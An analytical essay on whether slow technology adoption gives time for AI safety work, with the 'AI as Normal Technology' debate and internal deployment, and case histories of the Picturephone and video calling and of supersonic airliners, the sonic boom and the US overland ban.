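# Whether slow adoption buys time for AI safety: evidence from technologies that worked but did not spread

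## The argument that slow adoption leaves time for safety

Technologies take very different lengths of time to spread, and how well they work explains only part of the difference. AT&T was selling a working video telephone in 1970, half a century before video calls became routine in offices. Concorde carried paying passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner has done so since. Economists and historians have long studied such gaps, mostly because a technology that few people use adds little to economic growth.

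If AI spreads as slowly as many earlier technologies did, years may pass between when an AI system becomes capable of some harm and when enough people use it for the harm to happen. Those years would be safety time, meaning extra time in which people could build protection against a given harm before it becomes possible.

### From invention to wide use

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor divide a technology's path to widespread use into stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. Invention is the development of a new method, such as the large language model. They use "innovation" to mean product development based on that method. Adoption is the decision of a person, firm or government to use the product. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population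 or an economy. In an example from a review on Jotwell, an online law journal, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is a product, and diffusion occurs when many law firms adopt the tool.

Narayanan's slide deck for the World Bank, which shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example, a measure and some obstacles for each stage. It also divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws that follows.

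| Stage | Example in AI | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
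| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Availability is a poor guide to how far a technology has spread, because a developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish this deployment from diffusion, which depends on how many people use the model, for how long and for what.

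Adoption friction means anything, other than technical failure, that delays the use of a working technology. A working technology is one that has done its intended job in real use, whether or not it made money. Friction comes in four main kinds, which overlap a good deal.

Economic friction is the cost of the product or of whatever a buyer needs to use it. Many people who heard about the internet in the 1990s waited years for the price of a personal computer to fall. Social friction covers habit, distrust and open opposition. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of people who resist driverless cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Regulatory friction comes from law, licensing and liability, and the same paper cites bans on legal advice from AI as an example.

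Infrastructural friction arises when a technology needs surroundings that nobody has built yet. The standard case is the electrification of factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed in the productivity statistics. Owners who installed electric motors gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers to match. So it was not irrational for other owners to hold back, and a better motor would not have changed their minds.

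### The four premises

The argument from slow adoption to safety has four premises:

1. Working technologies often spread slowly.
2. AI will meet the same friction.
3. AI's dangers arise from wide use.
4. People will use the delay to make AI safer.

The argument works as a general reassurance only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats the four as independent, should put the chance that all are true at about 41%. A premise can also hold for some harms and not others. Premise 3 might hold for mass unemployment, which requires a great many employers to adopt AI, but not for a harm that a single company could cause. The argument would then be some reassurance about jobs but none about the harm from that company.

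Evidence on premise 2, that AI will meet the same friction, is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour and make decisions about them, such as estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computing power or money to use AI. But coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release, according to the same report. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called AI adoption "surprisingly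 slow" given what is possible, according to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026), but he sells AI and would probably find any rate of adoption slow.

Current figures probably cannot settle this argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts ChatGPT's record user growth with the lack of any visible effect on the economy as a whole. That lack of effect is consistent with slow integration, but also with the early part of a productivity J-curve, the pattern in which a new technology yields little while firms reorganise around it and a lot afterwards. The review leaves open whether far more capable systems would face the same barriers, and suggests that finding out may require observing how such systems are adopted.

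Premise 4, that people will use the delay, tends to get less scrutiny than it should. Its best theoretical support is an economic model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023). In this model, several sectors can adopt a new technology that raises productivity but carries a risk of misuse, and society can learn about the risk as time passes. The best path for society is gradual and convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and speeds up later, because waiting allows time to learn. But the model describes the pace that a well-informed regulator would choose, whereas friction holds back whatever happens to be expensive, unfamiliar or illegal, which may not be the thing that most needs studying.

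Societies adapt to new risks over time, partly without anyone planning it, but according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) the process usually benefits from deliberate planning and effort. Some safety work may also be hard to do early. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among possible objections to slowing AI, the idea that safety research goes best just before the dangerous system arrives. If work done well ahead of time is nearly useless, delay would add little safety, though it would do no harm. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* assumes, by contrast, that safety progress takes time, and argues that the amount of time matters even if AI systems do most of the research.

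Some of the people most worried about AI do not count on friction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group would slow AI research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. This plan would slow the development of AI, whereas friction mainly slows its use.

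### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest current case that AI's effects will be slow. They use "normal" to describe technologies such as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI, too, to transform the economy over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in September 2025. It starts from the many steps between a gain in capability and an effect on society. Someone has to turn the capability into a product, others have to decide to use it, and organisations and sometimes laws have to change before it makes much difference. Benefits and risks both arise at deployment, and each earlier step gives individuals, firms and governments a chance to shape what happens. Many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside the AI. A system that redesigns itself does not shorten a clinical trial, rewrite a liability rule or learn what an organisation's staff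 know but have never written down. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the speed at which capabilities improve matters less than it seems to, and that policymakers should concentrate on deployment.

A comparison in the original essay shows how an outside limit can slow improvement. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced data for improving the technology further. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

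The four premises cover only part of what Narayanan and Kapoor believe about safety. They describe their economic and safety arguments as largely separate. Their economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion, and their safety argument is mainly that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend. They also expect organisations to screen out untrustworthy systems before giving them power. A reader could therefore reject the argument from slow adoption and still accept their case for control. They treat premise 4 more as advice than as a forecast. They recommend a policy of resilience, which includes early warning systems, defences against known risks and incident reporting, all of which somebody has to build.

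They openly exclude military AI from their analysis on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large omission, because a military has unusual reasons to adopt AI despite the obstacles. Their own comparison with nuclear technology suggests the omission could matter, since countries raced each other to build nuclear weapons but had no equivalent race over nuclear power.

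The other main weak point is recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI systems will do AI research and build better AI systems, which then do the same. *AI as Normal Technology* treated a gradual increase in automation as more likely than a sudden break. A footnote to the September restatement concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 this condition was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some such discontinuity comes. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still held that human and organisational change, more than capability, would set the pace, but they also announced research on how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

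Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known critics, members of the AI Futures Project, see this as the whole dispute. They wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very fast. Their reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, ending in systems so capable that any list of things AI cannot do becomes irrelevant.

### Public and internal deployment

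Public and internal deployment bear very differently on premise 3, that AI's dangers arise from wide use. Public deployment makes a model available to customers or the public, while internal deployment makes it available only inside the organisation that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, adapt this definition of internal deployment from an earlier international report on AI safety. They expect the most advanced systems to be used inside AI companies first, and some never to be released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, stress that internal deployment goes beyond testing, since the system already performs tasks and produces value for its maker. They call it "upstream" of public deployment. A company that uses its best models to speed up its research is deciding which models the public will get, and when.

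Most of the friction described above slows adoption outside the company that develops a model. The developer can use the model itself without finding buyers, winning over a wary public or waiting for customers to rebuild their offices. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own AI research, while policymakers and the public lack the information to measure the risks. A harm's adoption threshold is the share of potential users that must adopt a technology before that harm can occur. If a harm can begin inside one company, its threshold is close to zero, and slow adoption elsewhere does not postpone it.

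This exposes an ambiguity in the normal-technology thesis. The claim that risks arrive with deployment is literally true of a model that does damage inside the company that built it, because the company has deployed it. But the reassuring part of the thesis, that many outside decisions each offer a chance to intervene, fits public deployment much better. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build AI as capable and adaptable as top human workers on its own, because development would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit its pace. Yet both sides agree in the same statement that rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. That agreement is hard to reconcile with premise 3 in its unqualified form.

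### Which technologies can test the argument

Only some historical cases can test Premise 1, that working technologies often spread slowly. A useful case has to meet two conditions. The technology must have demonstrably worked in real use, because otherwise the delay may only reflect unfinished engineering. Its use must also have fallen far short of forecasts made by people whose money or public plans depended on them. Without such a forecast, it is hard to tell a delayed technology from one that never had many potential users.

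Video calling, supersonic passenger flight, personal aircraft and nuclear power meet both conditions. So do driverless cars, which are themselves an AI technology. Language models clearly meet the first condition, but whether their use has fallen short depends on which forecast we compare it with and how we measure use.

These cases are a biased sample because they were chosen for spreading more slowly than forecast, which leaves out technologies that spread on schedule or faster. They therefore cannot show how often friction holds back a working technology. They are better evidence of which obstacles slowed adoption, how long those obstacles lasted and what removed them. Each obstacle can then be checked against the situation of AI, both inside and outside the companies that build it.

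## Video calling: fifty years from the Picturephone to Zoom

In April 1927 Herbert Hoover, then the US Secretary of Commerce, spoke from Washington to the president of the telephone company AT&T in New York. AT&T's president could see Hoover on a screen, but Hoover could only hear him. The equipment took up half a room. *The Videotelephone*, Snyman's (2023) history of the device, reports that AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had a two-way version by 1930. The American public could first try one in 1964.

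### The Picturephone

Visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair could use AT&T's desktop Picturephone to call an exhibit at Disneyland. They later told a market research agency that the equipment was too bulky, the controls unfriendly and the picture too small, according to the Early Television Foundation's *Bell Systems Picturephones*. That summer AT&T also opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* puts the price of a three-minute call at $16 to $27. Only about 70 people used the booths in the first six months, and AT&T had removed them by 1968, according to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service*.

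AT&T redesigned the set and continued with the project. Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of its house magazine, opens with a forecast by Julius Molnar, the laboratory's executive vice president. He predicted that before the end of the century the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication, much as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams, and would make many trips unnecessary. Bell Labs was then testing 41 sets in Westinghouse Electric Corporation offices in Pittsburgh and New York, and reported that users were enthusiastic. It expected to sell first to large corporations, whose executives in different cities already needed to talk to each other, and later to households.

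Commercial service began in Pittsburgh on 30 June 1970, with 38 sets at eight companies. A subscriber paid $160 a month, roughly $1,300 in today's money, for one set and 30 minutes of calls, plus 25 cents for each further minute. AT&T projected 100,000 sets by 1975, according to BizTech Magazine (2017), which quotes the company's own history. Digital Trends gives a lower forecast of 50,000 sets by 1975, rising to a million by 1980.

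By July 1974 Pittsburgh had five Picturephone sets left. National counts differ, with PhoneArena giving a peak of about 500 subscribers, most of them in Chicago, and Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* giving only 100 in 1973. Even the higher count is about 1% of the lower forecast. AT&T gave up on the product in 1973 after spending about $500 million, although at least one installation ran until 1976.

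The Picturephone worked. It showed black-and-white video at 30 frames a second, at a quality that Bell Labs compared to a home television, and users placed a call by pressing one extra button before dialling.

### From the videophone to the computer

In 1982 AT&T launched a videoconferencing service for businesses in 11 cities, believing that half of all business meetings could take place by video. It closed the service after three years. Mitsubishi released videophones in 1986 and 1987, but most Japanese makers left the market within a few years. AT&T's next home model, the VideoPhone 2500, went on sale in 1992 for $1,499. It worked in colour over an ordinary telephone line and stayed on the market until 1995.

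Just before that launch, students at Washington University assessed the videophone's prospects in *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992). They cited a marketing survey in which 34% of Americans were interested in owning a videophone but would not pay more than $225. They also surveyed fifteen people who worked or studied in computing and telecommunications. The median guess was that 20% of American businesses and 1% of households would own a videophone by 2002. One respondent expected video calling to enter the home as a computer attachment rather than as a separate appliance.

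Skype, released in 2003, later offered free video calls to anyone with a computer, a camera and an internet connection. In the first half of 2010 it had 124 million connected users, who made 95 billion minutes of calls in those six months. Video accounted for about 40% of the minutes between Skype users, according to eWeek's *Skype Files for IPO*. By that summer, 19% of American adults had tried a video call, according to Pew Research Center's *Video calling and video chat*. But only 4% of American internet users made one on any given day, up from 2% in April 2009, according to Vator (2010).

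Apple's FaceTime followed in 2010 and Zoom in 2013, and WhatsApp added video in 2016. With the lockdowns of 2020, the share of British online adults who made a video call at least once a week rose from 35% to 71%, according to Computer Weekly's *Lockdown drives UK internet and videoconferencing surge*, citing the regulator Ofcom. Among people over 65, it rose from 22% in February to 61% in May. Zoom's British users rose from 659,000 in January to about 13 million in April, Netimperative reported from the same research.

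### Price and bandwidth

For most of this history, video calls were expensive because they needed so much bandwidth (how much information a line can carry). A Picturephone call used three pairs of copper wires instead of the usual one, and the two pairs that carried the picture needed a device about every mile to correct the signal. The picture needed about 300 times the bandwidth of a voice. For calls beyond six miles, Bell Labs converted the signal into a digital stream of 6.3 million bits a second.

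The VideoPhone 2500 avoided the special wiring by squeezing everything into 19,200 bits a second, about one 330th of the Picturephone's rate. This limited the picture to at most ten frames a second, or two when the user chose the sharpest image. Few buyers would pay for the Picturephone's good picture in 1970, and the VideoPhone was still too expensive in 1992 even with a poor one. Home broadband, which people mostly bought for other reasons, later solved the problems of both picture quality and price.

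The best-known dissent is *Anatomy of a failure*, a 1992 article by A. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager. Noll wrote that the failure had little to do with technology or cost, because a picture added little to a telephone call and for some users made it worse. The survey ceiling of $225 is evidence against his claim about cost, since it suggests that a fair number of people wanted a videophone at about a seventh of AT&T's price. But price cannot be the whole explanation. In 2010 Skype's video calls were free, yet four out of five American adults had never made a video call on any service.

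### The network effect

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The video telephone is an extreme case, because the first one sold is useless until someone else has one.

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 telephone users, each person regularly calls 50 others, and 100 people chosen at random subscribe to a video service. Each contact has about a one in 1,000 chance of being a subscriber, so the average subscriber has 0.05 contacts to call by video, and about 95 of the 100 have none. One more subscriber gives each of the others a one in 2,000 chance of having someone new to call. The average rises to five contacts at 10,000 subscribers and 25 at 50,000. Everyone pays the same monthly fee throughout, so the earliest subscribers get the least for their money, but the service becomes more useful only if they join.

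Bell Labs had an economist working on this problem just as the Picturephone was failing. Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, used video calling as an example of how hard it is to start such a service. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs’ 1974 Model of Facebook*, sets out a simple version. Let *w* be what a person would pay if everyone else subscribed, *f* the share of people who currently subscribe, and *p* the price. The person wants the service if *f* × *w* is at least *p*. If the values of *w* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of people who want the service is 1 − *p*/*f*. Membership stops changing when that share equals *f*, which happens at

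*f* = (1 ± √(1 − 4*p*)) / 2

and also at zero, since nobody wants a network with no members.

At a price of 0.16, meaning 16% of what the keenest customer would pay if everyone had the service, the formula gives two equilibrium subscription levels, 20% and 80%. If fewer than 20% of people subscribe, some find the service poor value and leave, which makes it worse for the rest, until nobody remains. If more than 20% subscribe, the service grows until it reaches 80%. The lower level is therefore the critical mass, and cutting the price to 0.09 reduces it to 10%. Above a price of 0.25 the service cannot survive, even though nearly three quarters of people would pay slightly more than that if everyone had it.

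It follows that a temporary push past the critical mass can have a permanent effect, because growth continues after the push ends. The critical mass also approaches zero as the price does, so free software should have solved most of the problem. If it did not, something other than price must have deterred people, perhaps the trouble of setting up the software or the discomfort of being watched.

People who mostly call each other can form a useful network among themselves, which is why AT&T began with large companies. A Chicago hospital that ran its own Picturephone system from March 1973 to April 1976 provides a rough test of this. The system carried up to 1,800 calls a month, or about 60 a day, so people did use it when they had others to call. *The use of picturephone service in a hospital* (Noll and Woods, 1979) reports interviews with the staff, in which the heavier users rated fast access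 above every other feature. This suggests that the picture was not the main attraction.

### Reluctance to be seen

When Noll polled his lecture audiences, some people wanted to see the person at the other end of the line, but very few wanted to be seen. A number raised their hands when he asked who would pay extra to avoid having video, according to his 1992 newspaper article, quoted in *The PicturePhone* by NYU Poly Archives. A show of hands at a lecture is weak evidence, although commentators at the time often made the same complaint about being seen. Molnar had conceded in 1969 that new users felt self-conscious, but said the feeling wore off. A British Telecom manager said much the same in 1991, but both men worked for companies with videophones to promote.

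The lockdowns tested the point on a far larger scale. Reluctance did not stop most people from making video calls once the alternative was to see nobody. That reluctance had probably been real but weaker than Noll thought.

The VP-100, a videophone for sign language, sold very well as soon as it went on sale in 2003, according to Snyman. Deaf people who sign need to see each other to converse, so they get little from a voice call. Hearing customers, by contrast, already had the telephone, which did most of what they needed for far less money.

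### How scholars explain the failure

Noll's explanation, that most people had no need for the product, fits the 1970s fairly well but the later record badly. In 1992 he still saw no evidence of widespread demand for video calls, yet within two decades Skype users were making billions of minutes of them. Kraut and Fish (1995), in *Prospects for video telephony*, had already replied that he overstated the failure, citing field trials in which people kept using videophones. Noll seems to have treated need as a fixed fact about people, when it also depends on price and the available alternatives. He compared video calls with telephone calls, whereas people in 2020 compared them with meetings they could not attend.

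*On the persistence of lackluster demand* (Wymbs and Schnaars, 2004) offers a broader account, with five reasons for the failure, which Snyman lists as a depressed economy, too few other users, high prices, poor pictures and a lack of need. The economy is the weakest of these, since demand stayed low through the better years of the 1980s and 1990s. The other four hold up well, although the list doesn't show how much each one mattered. The paper also argues more generally that products that depend on a complex system face more obstacles than products that work alone. Computers and smartphones avoided this problem because people bought them for other purposes and video calling came almost free.

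The historian Lipartito (2003), in *Picturephone and the information age*, questions whether the Picturephone should be called a failure. He wrote that when a bold project fails, others "continue along the same road" (quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure*). The 1969 plans give him some support, because Bell Labs intended customers to dial into computers over the Picturephone network and machines to exchange data over it at about a million bits a second. On this view, the Picturephone was an early attempt at something like the internet. That may be right about AT&T's ambitions, but it does not explain why so few customers subscribed. The video calls that finally spread also ran over a different network.

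### Was video calling stuck?

On one reading of 2020, video calling had stalled because too few people had started using it. The software was good, most people already owned a suitable device, and calls were free, but proposing a video call was not normal. Then the lockdowns made almost everyone try it at the same time. People found it convenient and kept doing it after the lockdowns ended. Rohlfs's model predicts this pattern when a temporary push carries a service past its critical mass. The speed of the change also supports this reading. Neither the price nor the technology changed much between February and May 2020, so whatever had been holding back the over-65s could be removed in a few weeks.

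The objection is that video calls were already common by the late 2000s, at least between friends and relatives who lived far apart, and that the pandemic only gave people more occasions for them. Skype's figures support this, as does the fact that 35% of British online adults made weekly video calls before the lockdown, which is well above negligible use. However, estimates for 2018 conflict. Snyman cites one writer who put video calls at a tiny fraction of all calls, and a study by Vonage, which sells calling services, that found them as popular as voice calls.

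Both readings are probably right, but about different uses. Personal video calls had been spreading steadily for a decade, while video meetings between colleagues in the same city look more like a habit that everyone had to adopt together. The continued use of video calls after the lockdowns is weaker evidence for the "stuck" reading than it first seems, because many people kept working from home and so still had reasons to call that they didn't have in 2019. Ofcom's figures come from the height of the lockdown, so they don't show how much of the increase lasted.

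The dispute matters because it changes the adoption lag, the time between a technology first working and reaching a stated level of use. Video calling took 50 years from the Picturephone's launch in 1970 to reach weekly use by most British online adults, or 17 years counting from Skype's release. It took 40 years from the Picturephone's launch for a fifth of American adults to have tried a video call. Snyman counts from the first imagined videophones, in 1878, and gets a lag of 142 years.

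A shock could have ended only the last part of that delay. If a pandemic had struck in 1975, the whole country would have had only a few hundred sets, and AT&T would have needed years to make millions more and wire homes and offices for them. By 2020 cost and infrastructure were no longer obstacles, and only habit, a lack of occasion and some embarrassment still held people back. Such obstacles can last for more than a decade and then disappear within weeks. Anyone counting on them to buy time for AI safety can expect little warning before that time runs out, and may not have used it to prepare. When video calling surged in 2020, some people joined strangers' calls to cause mischief or share hateful material, as the BBC's *UK's internet use surges to new highs during lockdown* describes. Many users were unprepared for these intrusions, even though free video calling was well over a decade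 old.

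## Supersonic passenger flight: stopped by noise, cost and law

Supersonic airliners faced high costs and few customers, as the videophone did, but they also faced a legal ban, which the videophone never did. Since 1973 the United States has prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its territory without special permission. Supersonic flight is therefore a good case for asking how much delay comes from law and how much would have happened anyway.

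### The sonic boom

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure disturbances it makes, which pile up into shock waves along its length. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to replace the ban, explains that these waves merge into two as they travel through the air, one at the nose and one at the tail. People on the ground hear a crack like nearby thunder.

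Many people think the boom happens once, when the aircraft passes the speed of sound. In fact the shock waves trail behind the aircraft in a cone for as long as it stays supersonic, and everyone the cone sweeps over hears a boom. In still, uniform air the angle *μ* between the cone's side and the flight path satisfies

sin *μ* = 1/*M*

where *M* is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At Mach 2 the angle is 30 degrees. The boom from an aircraft 17 km up then reaches the ground about 29 km behind it, some 50 seconds after it has passed overhead.

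From that height the boom covers a strip roughly 80 km wide, so a 4,000 km flight across the United States would expose about 320,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Poland. Concorde's boom raised the air pressure on the ground by about two pounds per square foot, a thousandth of normal air pressure. That is enough to startle people, rattle windows and occasionally break one.

### The Oklahoma City tests

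In 1964 the FAA tested whether a city would tolerate regular sonic booms. From February to July, military jets made 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day, starting at about seven in the morning. The planned strength was between one and two pounds per square foot, close to what engineers expected from a supersonic airliner. Interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center questioned nearly 3,000 residents up to three times during the tests.

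In the first round, more than 90% said they could learn to live with eight booms a day. By the last round, that share had fallen to 73%, and about a quarter said they could not. Residents made about 15,000 complaints and nearly 5,000 claims for damage, mostly cracked plaster and broken glass. The FAA rejected most of the claims, which made people angrier.

FAA officials stressed that a large majority could accept the booms, but acceptance fell as people heard more of them. The test conditions also favoured acceptance, since there were no booms at night and an air force base and an FAA centre employed many people in Oklahoma City. Residents who hoped to stop the flights had a reason to exaggerate. Even so, if a quarter of the people under a national network of supersonic routes could not accept the booms, that would have been many millions of people.

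### Three programmes

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and the Soviet Union and the United States soon had rival projects.

| | Concorde | Tupolev Tu-144 | Boeing 2707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Britain and France | Soviet Union | United States |
| First flight | March 1969 | December 1968 | None |
| Aircraft built | 20, including 6 for testing | 16 | None completed |
| Cruising speed | Mach 2 | About Mach 2 | Mach 2.7 (planned) |
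| Passenger service | 1976–2003 | November 1977 to June 1978 | None |

Concorde's backers forecast a market of about 350 aircraft, and airlines held options on up to 100. Only the French and British state airlines, Air France and BOAC (later part of British Airways), placed firm orders that lasted, for nine aircraft between them. The same two airlines eventually took the last five, which nobody else would buy, for very little. Development cost more than £1 billion, compared with a 1962 estimate of £150–170 million, although inflation explains part of the increase.

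The Tu-144 flew before Concorde but was a much worse airliner. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing all six crew and eight people on the ground. Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, later flew passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan, but ended the service after 55 flights, shortly after a newer version of the aircraft crashed on a test flight. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union allowed supersonic passenger flights over land, where almost all of this route lay, but it still gave up the service. This is weak evidence about demand, however, because the aircraft was unreliable and extremely noisy inside.

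The American aircraft was to carry 250 to 300 people, and the FAA predicted sales of 500 by 1990. The federal government was paying most of the development cost. Opponents objected to this expense and to the noise around airports, and some scientists feared that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding. By then supporters had largely accepted that the aircraft would fly supersonically only over oceans. No private investor took over the funding, which suggests that few people expected the aircraft to repay its costs under that restriction.

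### The ban of 1973

The FAA proposed a ban on supersonic flight over land in 1970 and adopted it in March 1973. According to the FAA, public anger at the boom tests led to the rule. Researchers could not identify a level of boom that people would accept, and existing technology could not reliably monitor or control booms in flight. So the agency banned supersonic speed instead of limiting the noise. It said at the time that it had no objection to supersonic speed as such, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

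The FAA then took more than fifty years to write a rule for such aircraft. In 1978 it added a ban on booms reaching the American coast from flights out at sea. It proposed takeoff and landing noise limits for new supersonic aircraft in 1990, but withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. A second attempt in 2020 stalled when the agency turned to negotiating an international standard. Neither proposal would have lifted the overland ban. For much of this period no company had an airliner ready to fly, so nobody had a strong reason to press the FAA to act faster.

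### Would Concorde have spread without the ban?

Concorde burned roughly 17 litres of fuel per seat for every 100 km, while an early Boeing 747 burned about five. On a flight from London to New York, Concorde used around 950 litres per seat and the 747 around 280. The extra fuel became much more expensive after October 1973, when the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

Fares were correspondingly high. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London cost $7,995, more than thirty times the cheapest fare on the route. Concorde saved about seven hours over the round trip, so a passenger switching from the cheapest ticket paid about $1,100 for each hour saved. Most Concorde passengers would otherwise have flown first class, so their extra cost was far smaller, but there were never many first-class passengers.

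Maintenance was expensive partly because the fleet was so small. Few other customers needed Concorde's engines or spare parts, and the cost of specialist engineering was spread over only the 14 aircraft in service. Each aircraft also flew little. The busiest logged about 23,000 hours in 27 years, or under 900 a year, while a long-haul 747 commonly flies more than 4,000. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people and stopped flights for over a year. In 2003 both airlines retired the aircraft, citing weak demand and rising maintenance costs.

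Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argued against the ban in *Make America Boom Again*, a 2016 paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. They argued that it closed the most valuable market for supersonic aircraft and so discouraged companies from developing better ones, and they wanted a noise limit instead. Concorde's history gives this some support. In 1979 and 1980 the American airline Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas at just under the speed of sound, as the law required. Passengers saved almost no time, the flights were usually less than half full, and Braniff ended the service. A larger market would also have spread the development costs over more aircraft and might have paid for an improved version.

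The economist David Henderson was much more critical of the aircraft itself, arguing in *Two British Errors* (1977) that Concorde's costs far exceeded anything it was likely to earn. The timing of the cancellations fits his view fairly well. Pan Am and TWA, the American airlines whose orders mattered most, gave up their options in January 1973, two months before the FAA adopted the ban. They had known for nearly three years that a ban was likely, so the timing does not rule out the law as a cause, but they also knew the aircraft's running costs.

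The routes over water are better evidence, because supersonic flight was always legal there. Airlines flew Concorde to Rio de Janeiro, Caracas, Washington and Miami at various times, but dropped all of these routes. By the mid-1990s New York was the only destination with a regular year-round service. If the ban had been the main obstacle, the legal routes should have done better. They are an imperfect test, because Concorde could not cross the Pacific without stopping, and the Pacific is where a fast aircraft saves the most time.

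Without the ban, airlines would probably have bought more Concordes, perhaps a few dozen, and flown them between New York and Los Angeles for the same sort of customer. Concorde would still have used more than three times as much fuel per seat as its competitor, so it probably would not have become an ordinary way to travel. The ban may have done more to discourage later supersonic jets. A company that developed a quiet one in the 1980s still could not legally have flown it at supersonic speed from New York to Los Angeles.

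### The attempt to lift the ban

Two ways of dealing with the boom have now reached flight tests. One is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground than at cruising height, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft is slow enough, the shock waves turn back before reaching the ground. Engineers call this Mach cutoff. Boom Supersonic, an American company that plans to build an airliner, first flew its small XB-1 test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025. On 10 February it demonstrated Mach cutoff, according to the FAA. NASA had already shown the effect in research flights that left only a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise.

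This imposes a severe speed limit. Sound travels at about 295 metres a second at cruising height and 340 near the ground on a mild day, so in still air the limit is 340/295, or about Mach 1.15. Ignoring takeoff and landing, a 4,000 km journey would take about 3.3 hours, compared with 4.4 at an ordinary airliner's Mach 0.85 and 1.9 at Concorde's Mach 2. Passengers would save a little over an hour, less than half of what Concorde could have saved.

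The other approach is to change the aircraft's shape so that its shock waves do not merge into a loud boom. NASA's X-59, which Lockheed Martin built for this purpose, first flew in October 2025 and first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*). By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53 (Ryan 2026, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*). NASA expects it to make a thump of about 75 decibels on a scale of perceived loudness, compared with more than 100 for Concorde. By the common rule of thumb that ten decibels doubles the loudness, the thump would be less than a fifth as loud.

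That figure is still a prediction. A chase plane accompanied the X-59 on all of its first 25 flights, and on the supersonic ones the chase plane's booms drowned out any sound the X-59 made, according to NASA's (2026) account of the 25th flight. NASA will run acoustic tests next, then fly the X-59 over American towns and survey residents, in a gentler version of the FAA's tests over Oklahoma City.

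The law began to change before those results. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The agency signed its proposal on 30 June 2026, nearly seven months late. *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) reports that it did so after significant pressure from Congress and the White House. The proposed rule would let civil aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the pressure from any boom stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface, about one eighteenth of Concorde's. Operators would have to show the FAA that they could meet this limit, but would no longer need permission for each area they flew in. Aerospace America points out that the limit is based on pressure, not on how much the noise annoys people.

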